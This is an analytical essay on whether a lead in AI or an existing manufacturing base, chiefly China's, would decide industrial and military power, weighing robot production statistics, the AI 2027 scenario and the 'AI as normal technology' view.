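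According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), measurable progress ran at about 65 percent of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, while most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project also expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

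Superintelligence, which comes at the end of that period, would then arrive about two and a half years later than in the story. If the robots slipped by as much, production in the race ending would reach a million robots a month around mid-2031. Nobody can grade the robot forecasts yet, because they concern 2028. The AI Futures Project has also pointed out that 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI in its forecasts, and that its median dates were somewhat later. In its *AI 2040* (2026), a plan for delaying superintelligence, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

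### How better AI could become more output

One way is for AI to direct people, as in the first of Forethought's three stages. In *AI 2027*, every factory worker gets instructions from AI, while other copies call suppliers to track every part. This could help a country that is short of machinists. But it would give the leader little advantage over a close rival, because a model six months older could probably also give new workers step-by-step assembly instructions.

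Having the better AI should matter more in product design. An AI could test thousands of robot arm designs in simulation and build only the few that looked best. The AI Futures Project accepts that it would still need physical tests, but far fewer than human engineers would. The leader in AI could also design around its shortages, for example with a robot that needs fewer precision gearboxes. Better design would make up for some missing industrial capacity, as long as the remaining parts were available.

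The leader in AI might also learn more from each robot it builds. Suppose two countries start with the same costs and total output, and the leader's costs halve with every two doublings of total output, while its rival's halve with every three. The leader's costs fall to a quarter once its total output has grown 16-fold, but the rival's output has to grow 64-fold for the same reduction. Better AI could therefore offset a fourfold difference in production, but not a much larger one, and a country that makes few robots has few to learn from. China has the world's largest installed base of industrial robots, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China.

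The leader in AI could get factories faster by buying them. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion in the scenario, and the project estimates that it could buy the plants it needs with a fraction of a percent of its shares (half a percent would be $50 billion). Owners who didn't want to sell might offer a partnership to get the new robot designs. The leader might also buy a machine tool maker in Germany or share profits with a battery firm in South Korea, but it couldn't buy a factory if the country's government forbade the sale.

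### Computing power as the leader's asset

The leader's most important physical asset is its AI chips. More chips let it run more copies of its AI and more experiments. In *AI 2027*, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power and the United States about 70 percent. The American government then makes OpenBrain's domestic rivals sell it most of their computing power, which raises the company's share from 20 to 50 percent and gives it five times as much as DeepCent. Clever human researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, but once AI does the research on both sides, the side with more chips also has more researchers.

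Yet in the scenario, OpenBrain's advantage in research speed is smaller than its five-to-one advantage in computing power. OpenBrain and DeepCent are about level in December 2027. By February 2028, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 200 times and DeepCent's 150 times, which makes OpenBrain a third faster, although American cyberattacks are slowing the Chinese company further.

Running factories needs much less computing than research does. In Binder's model, the computing power to do one worker's thinking costs about $3,300, so enough for a million workers would cost $3.3 billion. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that Chinese chips gave two to three times less performance for the money, which would raise the cost to about $10 billion at most. China could easily afford that if it could make or buy enough chips. MERICS finds that Chinese humanoid makers still depend on Nvidia's chips and software,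 so American export controls could do China more harm than the added cost alone would.

Industry also produces computing power. Aschenbrenner expected electricity and construction to limit the largest AI data centres before chips did, and he thought China might outbuild the United States on both. In a decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. He also warned that China could steal the algorithms, since security at American laboratories was so poor. This undercuts the idea that a lead in software comes first, because if the best AI needs the most power stations, an industrial lead could produce a lead in AI as well as the reverse.

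### Most of the factories are somewhere else

A design is no use until somebody has the tools and materials to make it and has tested it enough to know that it works. Most of Ford's work on the B-24's new gun turret, for example, was retooling rather than engineering. Some tests also take a fixed time, because an AI cannot speed up a test of motor wear unless it already knows how such motors fail.

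Most of the world's factories are outside the United States, many of them in China, so an American lead in AI would be limited by production lines that Americans don't control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) argues that the leading developers of AI will not necessarily gain the most from it, because putting AI to use is fairly independent of developing it. A leader could also lose the economic benefits if other countries withheld critical inputs, and the United States relies on China for several of them.

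Supporters of the second view can reasonably reply that factories without the best AI would be worth much less than factories with it, so their owners would have a strong reason to trade for access to it. An American company could offer a Japanese toolmaker better designs and cheaper production in return for a share of its output. The American company wouldn't need to own the plant, and the arrangement could start much sooner than a new factory in Ohio could.

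This reply weakens the view considerably, though, because if the leader has to trade for factories, their owners can bargain. A firm with a near-monopoly on an essential machine could demand a large part of the gains or wait for a better offer. How long it would have to wait depends on how far ahead the leader is. When the AI Futures Project graded its scenario, it found that the top American companies were at most two months apart, not three to nine months as in the scenario. With a gap that small, such a firm could play the companies off against one another unless Washington made them negotiate together.

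Foreign governments could also tax the plants, take them over or stop their exports in a war. The workers and managers would learn how the new products were made, and some of that knowledge would spread. Above all, the trade works best with allies. The United States would hardly want to give its best AI to Chinese arms makers, and China would hardly want American AI running its factories. So the second view holds only if the leader in AI also has enough factories, its own or its allies', to build what its AI designs, and gets them working before its rival catches up.

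## The view that today's manufacturing power starts ahead

If the leader in AI has to bargain for factories, the countries that already own them may have the advantage. Supporters of this third view accept that AI could transform production, but they expect good models to reach rivals much sooner than anyone can build new plants and train new suppliers. Once several countries have AI that can run a factory, the one with the most factories, currently China, will gain the most from it.

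### How large China's lead is

Manufacturing is usually measured by value added, which is what factories earn from their goods minus what they pay for materials and services. China accounted for 31 percent of the world total in 2022, almost 15 percentage points more than the United States and about twice its share, according to United Nations figures published by Voronoi, a website for data graphics. Other estimates are a little lower, such as the 27 percent for 2024 in Opportimes' *China leads global value-added manufacturing* (2025). These figures are in money, and many goods are cheaper in China, so its lead in physical output is probably larger.

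China's manufacturing lead is recent. ITIF's *New Study Finds US Share of Global Manufacturing Fall to 11 Percent* (2025), from a Washington think tank on technology policy, reports that the United States once had a quarter of world manufacturing, Japan 11 percent, Germany 8 percent and China 6 percent. As late as 2004, China's share was 9 percent. A country can therefore overtake the leading industrial power within a generation, but that is far too slow to help a country catch up if superintelligence arrives in the next few years, as some expect.

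### Who uses robots and who makes them

China also installs most of the world's industrial robots. The figures below come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, which summarises *World Robotics 2026*, the trade body's yearly count.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
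| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |

China accounted for 59 percent of the robots installed worldwide. It installed nine times as many as the United States and 2.7 times as many as the other four countries together. This is partly because China has far more factory workers than any of them, so the gap per worker is much smaller.

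Installation figures don't show who made the robots. In 2025, Chinese suppliers sold 195,000 of the robots installed in Chinese factories, or 55 percent. That was about a third of all robots installed worldwide, even without counting their exports. Foreign suppliers sold the other 159,000, and their sales in China grew by 27 percent, against 15 percent for Chinese firms. As a result, Chinese suppliers' share of the Chinese market fell slightly from 57 percent in 2024, after rising from 30 percent in 2020.

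Even the distinction between Chinese and foreign suppliers is unclear. Foreign brands make some of their robots in China, and the Chinese appliance company Midea owns Kuka, one of Germany's best-known robot makers.

Japan, Germany and South Korea are more important as robot makers than the table suggests. Japan's Fanuc and Yaskawa are among the world's largest robot companies. South Korea's Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, the American firm that makes the humanoid robot Atlas, and plans to build 30,000 Atlas robots a year by 2028, according to the blog post *The Robot Wars Are Here*. The post also lists two German firms, Neura Robotics and Agile Robots, that plan mass production. These are only plans, but the existing industry is large. Foreign suppliers sold more robots in China in 2025 than the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany installed combined. If China and the West stopped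 trading, some of those suppliers' manufacturing capacity would be stuck inside China, and the rest would lose its biggest market.

### The count of humanoids

Chinese firms lead by much more in humanoids. In August 2026, news outlets reported that Chinese firms had made over 97 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) attributes the figure to Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, via Bloomberg.

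Other counts of humanoid robot shipments differ. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* reports a count by Counterpoint Research. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports a count attributed to the research firm IDC. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, gives a Chinese industry committee's count.

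| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 worldwide | over 97% |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 worldwide | 86% for the top five makers, all Chinese |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 worldwide | 77.9% |
| Chinese industry committee | over 40,000 from China alone | 97% |

The committee counted about twice as many Chinese robots as any other source, so it probably uses a looser definition of a humanoid. Counterpoint's figure is compatible with 97 percent, since smaller Chinese makers could have made most of the remaining robots. IDC's figure is harder to explain, but it may refer to robots delivered in China rather than those made by Chinese firms. Smart Analytics Global also puts China's share of demand at just over 85 percent, below its share of production, according to Sputnik's *China Takes 97% of H1 Humanoid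 Robot Shipments* (2026). On any of these counts, Chinese firms make most of the world's humanoids.

But the humanoid market is small. Chinese makers shipped about 18,500 humanoids in six months on the first count, while China installs that many industrial robots in under three weeks. It is also unclear how much work the humanoids do. Smart Analytics Global assigns over 70 percent of shipments to industrial and commercial uses, while Semafor's *AgiBot passes Unitree as China’s top humanoid exporter* (2026) describes growing use in entertainment and research. Both could be true if the commercial category includes entertainment, such as performances in shopping centres.

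The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) finds that the use of humanoid robots in production is still limited to demonstrations and pilot projects. Ordinary industrial robots have fewer joints and are faster, more reliable and easier to control. The federation doesn't expect humanoids to become general factory helpers in the near or medium term. Its members include makers of ordinary industrial robots, which may bias its forecast, but the evidence so far supports it.

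The 97 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of what China can produce today, but better evidence of who could build robot bodies in large numbers if AI became good enough to control them. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo points out that China already has several firms in mass production, while Tesla has been showing prototypes of its humanoid, Optimus, for years.

### What a cluster of suppliers does

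Chinese robot makers can get most of what they need nearby. An executive of one Shenzhen firm told Chinese state television that the firm bought more than 90 percent of its key parts in China, according to Sputnik. Companies and state media have reasons to exaggerate the figure, and a robot with mostly Chinese parts could still depend on a foreign chip. Still, having many suppliers close together has advantages.

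A large manufacturing base lowers costs because customers share the expense of tooling up to make each part. Suppose that tooling for a new motor costs $2 million. A robot maker that needs 100,000 motors pays $20 in tooling for each. If makers of cars and drones order another 900,000, the tooling cost per motor falls to $2. Several suppliers of the same motor will also compete on price, and an engineer who has solved a problem for one firm may take the solution to the next.

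A cluster also saves time, and AI could make that advantage more valuable. For example, a new version of a robot joint might take two weeks to design and one week to test, with parts arriving in three days from a local supplier or four weeks from a distant one. Each round of design, delivery and testing would then take 24 days in the cluster and 49 days outside it. If AI cut the design work to one day, the rounds would take 11 and 36 days, and the firm in the cluster would go from being about twice as fast to more than three times as fast.

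Testing in simulation might also reduce the number of rounds. If a joint needed three rounds instead of ten, the firm outside the cluster would finish 75 days after a firm inside it, rather than 250. That would help the United States only with new designs, because suppliers still have to deliver every part once production starts.

Factories that use robots are also part of the cluster. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* describes robots working on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, through partnerships with Longcheer and Joyson. A robot maker with such customers can quickly learn what breaks. Automation, in turn, makes the customers more competitive. CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* cites a highly automated plant, owned by the carmaker Chang'an, that can build cars for 20 percent less than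 traditional methods.

### What the Chinese government wants from robotics

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, sets priorities that thousands of regional and industry plans must follow. According to the International Federation of Robotics' summary, it directs AI research towards physical uses and makes robots a main driver of growth. It aims to move from conventional automation to robots that use AI. Its timeline for humanoids is fairly cautious, with market entry expected only towards the end of the period. The plan also emphasises technological self-reliance and modernising older industries, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

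The government has since tried to speed up deployment. In June 2026 two central agencies began a national drive to put humanoids to work in factories, warehouses, hospitals and shops. According to the Wilson Center's *The Deployment Gap*, the aim is to find more than 100 valuable uses and be able to deploy tens of thousands of robots by the end of the year. Provincial governments and large state-owned companies must provide real workplaces, bring makers and users together, and check whether the robots improve productivity.

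This gives robot makers customers before their products are good enough to attract many on their own. It could also supply training data. Developers of language models could start from the text of the internet, but no comparable record exists of how to handle objects. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) concludes that the speed of progress will depend partly on high-quality data. Tens of thousands of robots in ordinary workplaces could collect a lot of it, but they might collect very little if managers leave them idle and keep them only to meet an official target.

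ITIF's *The U.S. Humanoid Robot Industry Is Falling Behind* (2026) argues that the United States lacks a robust national robotics strategy, so American businesses have been slower to adopt robots and domestic makers have had fewer customers. American robots made up only 5.4 percent of world robot exports in 2022.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, reached a similar conclusion in a March 2026 report on America's robot shortfall. According to Segye Ilbo's summary, the United States leads China in software and innovation but trails it in industrial capacity, workforce, the market for robots and the ability to carry out a national strategy. This supports the third view only if those weaknesses take longer to fix than China's weakness in software. The founder of Ghost Robotics, which supplies robots to the American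 military, sees the contest as American companies against the Chinese state and wants more cooperation with allies.

### Losing the race to AGI and winning the industrial one

In a Forethought podcast, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discussed whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. That depends on how much industry each state starts with, how late the loser of the AI race begins to automate, and how much of its output each state reinvests.

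Suppose that output doubles equally fast in every automated economy and stays flat until automation begins. The head start that a smaller industrial power needs to draw level is

head start = doubling time × log₂(rival's output ÷ own output)

Chinese manufacturing is about twice as large as American, so the United States needs a head start of one doubling time to catch up. If output doubles every year, that means one year. With a six-month lead, American output would have grown by 41 percent when China began to automate, and China would still produce 1.4 times as much.

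The United States would need more than three doublings to match China's yearly robot installations. But robots were only 1.4 percent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so a shortage of them would be easier to fix than a shortage of machinery or metals. Total manufacturing is therefore a better measure than robot installations. Including allies would also change the result, because the United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea together would start much closer to China's level.

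Reinvestment could matter even more than the starting point. Suppose both countries grew like the one-good economy described earlier. If the United States automated two years early but reinvested only 20 percent of its output, its output would grow by 16 percent in those two years. China, reinvesting half of its output, could match that growth in about six months.

An authoritarian government can raise reinvestment by keeping household incomes low, telling banks whom to lend to, and taking land for factories without long disputes. A democracy can do some of this in wartime, as the United States did in the 1940s, but voters would probably resist it in peacetime, especially if they had just lost their jobs to AI.

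Planned economies have usually wasted much of what they invested, partly because planners lacked the information that prices carry. AI might help with this. A listener who commented on the Forethought podcast suggested that, without a market, AI could perhaps calculate what a table costs to make, but that it would be much harder to work out how much people want the table. This would be less of a problem for a state that was mainly building machines and weapons, since the state would be the customer and would know roughly what it wanted.

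The argument works for China because China combines political control with a huge industrial base. It doesn't show that authoritarian states in general would win. Russia, for example, is authoritarian but lacks China's manufacturing capacity. Political control may also have disadvantages.

### The case against China

The economists Guo and Xu (2026) argue in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* that this view is mistaken. They observe that no industrial revolution has begun outside advanced democratic capitalism. The Soviet Union could concentrate resources on an achievement such as Sputnik, but it could not sustain the series of inventions in technology and business that an industrial revolution requires.

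The historical claim is too strong. Few people in Britain could vote when its industrial revolution began, and Imperial Germany was a leader in chemicals and electrical engineering but hardly a liberal democracy. The third view also doesn't require China to start the revolution, only to use technology that others may have invented.

Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) adds that the Soviet comparison understates China's strength. The Soviet economy never reached half the size of America's, while China's is about as large by some measures. Chatham House argues that China's leaders have kept political control without stifling innovation, by allowing private firms, good universities and contact with foreign researchers. Many observers once thought autocrats could not do both, because tight control would stifle innovation and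 looser control might bring them down. China now leads in electric cars, commercial drones and several other industries, which is hard to explain if authoritarian rule prevents innovation.

Weak demand is a better objection. Guo and Xu describe a Chinese economy with too much capacity, high unemployment and falling prices. They argue that high wages give American firms more reason to automate. Despite these problems, Chinese factories installed 20 percent more robots in 2025 than in 2024. *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026) shows that the growth was uneven. Carmakers installed 38 percent more robots, while installations fell by 37 percent in food and drink and by 92 percent in textiles.

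Weak consumer demand might even become an advantage in an arms race. Guo and Xu criticize the state for holding down household income, but doing so could also free output for new factories. Overcapacity is expensive for firms in peacetime, but some of it could serve as surge capacity in a war. The state would still have to buy the extra output, and Guo and Xu warn that it has already borrowed heavily to pay for its ambitions in AI and chips.

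Political control could also waste investment. Officials may support favoured projects long after they have failed, and state-backed firms often expect the government to rescue them. If China reinvested half its output but wasted a third of that investment, its doubling time in the one-good economy would rise from 2.3 years to 3.9. An authoritarian state could lose much of its advantage this way and still grow faster than a democracy that reinvested only 20 percent of its output.

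The evidence on data is mixed. Guo and Xu say the United States has the advantage in industrial and physical data as well as in text, and they blame Chinese censorship and officials who do not share the data they collect. But China had about two million industrial robots at work by 2024, and most humanoid robots go there. Many of the older robots repeat programmed motions, so another million of them would add very little useful data for training AI. If robots that learn from experience spread through Chinese factories first, the advantage in physical data should pass to China.

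Chips are China's most serious weakness. According to Guo and Xu, the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 percent, and export controls are widening the gap. China's share would probably be enough to run its factories, but a shortage of chips could delay development of the AI model that runs them. If the delay lasted two years and American output doubled each year, the United States would go from half of China's output to twice as much before China began to automate.

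## The view that change will be slow and power will shift gradually

A two-year delay matters so much in these calculations because output doubles every year once automation begins. Supporters of the fourth view don't expect output to grow that fast. They think firms, governments and armies will take decades to make full use of AI, however good the best models become, so no state will outbuild its rivals in a few years.

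Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for the view that change will be slow in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and they expect it to transform the economy, but slowly.

### Why adoption takes longer than invention

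Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several stages of technological change. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person or firm deciding to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require new laws and changes in how firms are organised. A breakthrough can suddenly speed up invention without speeding up the later stages.

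People who hold this view cite electricity as their main example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who switched to it gained little at first. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line. This required changes to buildings, hiring and training, most of which firms had to work out by trial and error.

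Progress is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help with a patient whose sepsis nobody has noticed. Danger also limits how quickly a system can learn through practice. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but they took over two decades because developers could not let unsafe cars drive freely on the roads. A robot learning to fill rocket motors with explosive propellant would face similar limits on practice.

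Firms also know a lot that nobody has written down. AI may therefore have to learn the work separately in each industry or even each company, and companies may refuse to share their data. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks a technology needs "essentially a human lifetime" to reshape the world economy. He suspects that human lifespans cause the delay, presumably because people who learned the old ways have to retire first.

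Surveys of AI use fit this account so far. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, in which 7 percent made significant use of AI and 27 percent did not use it at all.

Binder replies that AGI would spread through the economy more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains. This is a good answer to the electricity example, because factories had to reorganise around electric motors, while a robot that could follow instructions could take a worker's place in the existing layout. But even skilled recruits take time to learn an unfamiliar plant, and managers have to decide how far to trust them with explosives.

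Governments can also force faster change. The US government did so with its carmakers in 1942, and a state might also waive safety rules if it feared a rival. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and the pressures are different, so their essay is a poor guide to how fast a government would move if it felt threatened.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly. It describes this as a claim that worries about safety would hold people back. But other causes of delay would remain even without those worries. Ford's Willow Run plant, for example, was slow to get production going even though it was a wartime priority.

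### How the United States overtook Britain

Even slow change can alter the ranking of states because, as CSET points out, some adapt to new technologies more than others. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding tries to explain which states gain.

Ding thinks a great power rises by spreading a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses across the whole economy, faster than its rivals do. A common alternative theory is that it rises by dominating a new industry, such as cotton or chemicals, and collecting the profits. Ding thinks the number of ordinary engineers and firms that can use a technology matters more than who invented it, and so pays more attention to broad technical education than to star scientists.

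One of Ding's cases is the period from about 1870 to 1914. Germany dominated the most advanced part of the chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. On the usual theory, Germany should have replaced Britain as the leading economy, but the United States did. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools and the related methods for making interchangeable parts, which are uniform enough to fit any copy of the product. American arms makers developed these methods to make muskets and rifles. Toolmakers then sold similar machines to makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars.

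In the 1850s Britain sent officials to inspect American factories and bought American machines for its rifle works at Enfield, so it knew about the methods. But they spread much further in the United States, where colleges trained many mechanical engineers and industry agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts. In steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations, according to a review quoted by Ding's publisher.

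The United States also had a huge home market and plenty of coal and iron ore, so we cannot tell from this case how much of its rise came from diffusion. But the case is good evidence that a state can become the leading industrial power without inventing most of the technology. The rise also took decades. If AI let one of two equal economies grow a percentage point faster each year, that economy would be about 10 percent ahead after ten years and 35 percent after thirty, which would give the other state time to respond.

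In an interview with The Wire China, Ding argued that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. The evidence on AI is mixed. A Microsoft report ranked the United States twenty-fourth by the share of people using generative AI in the second half of 2025, and China installs nine times as many industrial robots as the United States. Ding's theory could therefore imply an American advantage if office software matters more, but a Chinese advantage if factory machines do, as is probably the case for arms production.

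### Why factories are not enough to copy advanced weapons

A state that catches up in industry may still be unable to make the best weapons. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), argue that weapons have become so complex that copying them is much harder than it was a century ago. Before the First World War, Germany quickly learned to build battleships that matched Britain's newest, partly by drawing on skills from its civilian industry. A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, while one of the 2010s had about 300,000.

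Each component can interfere with others through heat, vibration or radio signals, so the number of possible problems grows faster than the number of parts. Three hundred parts form about 45,000 pairs, and 300,000 parts form about 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Much of what they learn is known only to the teams that did the work, so stolen blueprints contain only part of it.

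Gilli and Gilli's main modern case is China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22, even though China had a vast industrial base and stolen American aerospace data in large quantities. The early J-20s used Russian engines. China has since put the aircraft into mass production, so complexity delayed China by about a decade but did not stop it.

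A newcomer with many factories could therefore make shells, trucks and simple drones in large numbers fairly soon, but it would need much longer to make good jet engines or quiet submarines. Adding more factories would not shorten the wait much, because the newcomer would still lack experience. AI might change this. Once an AI had learned to build jet engines, a state could copy it to every plant it owned, which it can't do with human engineers. But the AI would have to learn first, partly by building engines and running them until they failed.

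### Acemoglu's estimate and Binder's reply

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and a Nobel laureate, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. His calculation multiplies three numbers:

- the share of work, by value, that AI could affect, about 20 percent
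- the share of that work that would be worth automating within ten years, about 23 percent
- the saving in total costs on the work that firms do automate, about 14 percent

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

The last figure is based on experiments in which AI reduced labour costs by about 27 percent. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the saving as a share of total costs is about half as large.

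Binder criticizes a Nobel laureate, unnamed but evidently Acemoglu, for estimating that AI will raise GDP by only about 1 percent. (The gain in GDP is larger than the gain in productivity because higher productivity attracts investment.) Binder objects that the estimate in effect assumes AI will stay at its 2023 capabilities for a decade. He is right about the inputs, because the experiments used AI no newer than early 2023, and both the amount of work AI can do and the savings from using it have surely grown since.

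But better inputs alone would not produce an industrial explosion. Doubling all three numbers would raise Acemoglu's estimate only to 5.3 percent, or about half a percent a year. He adds up the savings from doing existing tasks more cheaply in an economy that still depends on human workers. His method is reasonable for AI that helps people with desk work, but it can't show what would happen if robots could run factories and build more robots.

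Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to expect gradual growth. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to work that machines can't yet do, so the automated part of the economy shrinks in value even as its output rises. This effect may well hold down measured GDP, but it matters less for military strength, because a missile that costs a tenth as much to make does the same damage.

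### Predictions for 2027 to 2030

Narayanan and Kapoor don't forecast robot production or the ranking of states, but past rates of change suggest what their view implies for both. The table compares these implications with the other views' predictions if AI becomes good enough to run factories.

| Measure | If change is slow | If another view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed worldwide each year, about 600,000 in 2025 | Growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, to between 1 and 1.5 million in 2030 | Automated production: output doubles every year or two |
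| Time from a new weapon design to a force that can use it | Still years for complex weapons, even for the leader in AI | AI lead: months for some decisive weapons |
| China's share of world manufacturing, 31 percent in 2022 | Changes by about one percentage point a year | Today's factories: rises sharply as AI spreads through Chinese plants |

China's share rose by roughly one percentage point a year between 2004 and 2022. By contrast, if American output doubled in a year while every other country's stayed flat, the American share would rise from about 16 to 28 percent.

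If AI doesn't become good enough by 2030, all three measures will probably look as they would under slow change, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about diffusion. A fairer test would start when AI can do a particular job. For example, people still fit most of the wiring in cars by hand. Suppose a robot could do this reliably and much more cheaply. If most car plants used it within three years, the case for slow change would look weak. If only a tenth of them used it after five years, Binder's comparison with skilled workers would look weak.

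In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor worked with three of the *AI 2027* authors to find points of agreement. According to an AI-generated abstract of the article, listed under Kapoor's name, AI will still fail at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029 and will remain unsuitable where very high reliability is essential. The abstract may overstate how certain the forecast is. If the forecast is right, people will still have to check the work in a munitions plant at the end of the decade.

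### What AI progress in 2025 and 2026 has changed

The case for slow change has weakened most in software. In April 2025, AI's effect on real software engineering seemed modest to Narayanan and Kapoor. Sixteen months later, Binder reported that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. AI coding tools are unusually easy for these companies to adopt, because their staff understand the tools and can test code with little effort before using it. Still, they show that organisations can change their habits quickly when the gain is large enough.

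A commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* recalled Narayanan saying he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In August 2026 Binder still found AI agents clumsy and had failed to automate his own job. His experience doesn't settle whether Narayanan's condition has been met, because an assistant could be very useful without replacing a researcher.

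Economic statistics have given Narayanan and Kapoor more support. In May, Thompson (2026) noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had once seemed vulnerable. In March, Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that the effects of generative AI had hardly begun to appear. But this is weak evidence against the other views, because Binder would also expect ordinary growth before AGI arrives.

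The arguments about physical production have held up better so far. Humanoid robots are still mostly in pilot projects, and AI's progress in writing code has not shown that it can quickly learn the unwritten skills needed to make a jet engine.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that hacking is an exception to the case for slow change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they write that an attacker can do harm without the slow work of getting an organisation to adopt AI. They also think that rival states can match the best AI within months. A state whose factories took twenty years to absorb AI could therefore still face a sudden attack on its power grid. If its rival's AI was a few months ahead, its defences might be weaker until it caught up.

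## How fast robot production could grow

Robots have to be built, so they can't spread in days as software like hacking tools can. Much of the dispute between the four views is therefore about how many robots the world's factories could build, and how soon.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has published a detailed estimate of how fast robot production could grow. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) supposes that robots become able to do most manual work within a few years, so demand for them is almost unlimited. It assumes that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and it mostly leaves out robots that build other robots.

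### Output in 2025

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |

The six-month doubling time for humanoid production is a poor guide to future growth. Going from a few hundred robots a year to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. In addition, most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, and they need only a limited number for that.

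Shipments have nonetheless kept doubling about every six months. Smart Analytics Global counted 5,100 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2025 and 19,100 in the same period of 2026, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. The number shipped is less certain than the growth rate. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Denain and Rivière give the trend some weight because makers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines and could do so if humanoids became more useful.

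Quadrupeds are a better guide because firms buy them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by more than 90 percent, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600. Robotic arms are an older product that makers were already producing in large numbers in the 1990s. Output then levelled off for a long time and grew again in the 2010s as Chinese manufacturing expanded.

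### How output grew in past emergencies

Denain and Rivière use two methods to estimate how much faster production could grow. One is to look at what happened when demand for other complex goods suddenly jumped. The growth factors below are one year's output divided by the previous year's, so a factor of 2 means output doubles in a year. The doubling times are calculated from the growth factors after the jump in demand.

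| Case | Growth factor before | Growth factor after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Small piloted (FPV) drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
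| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

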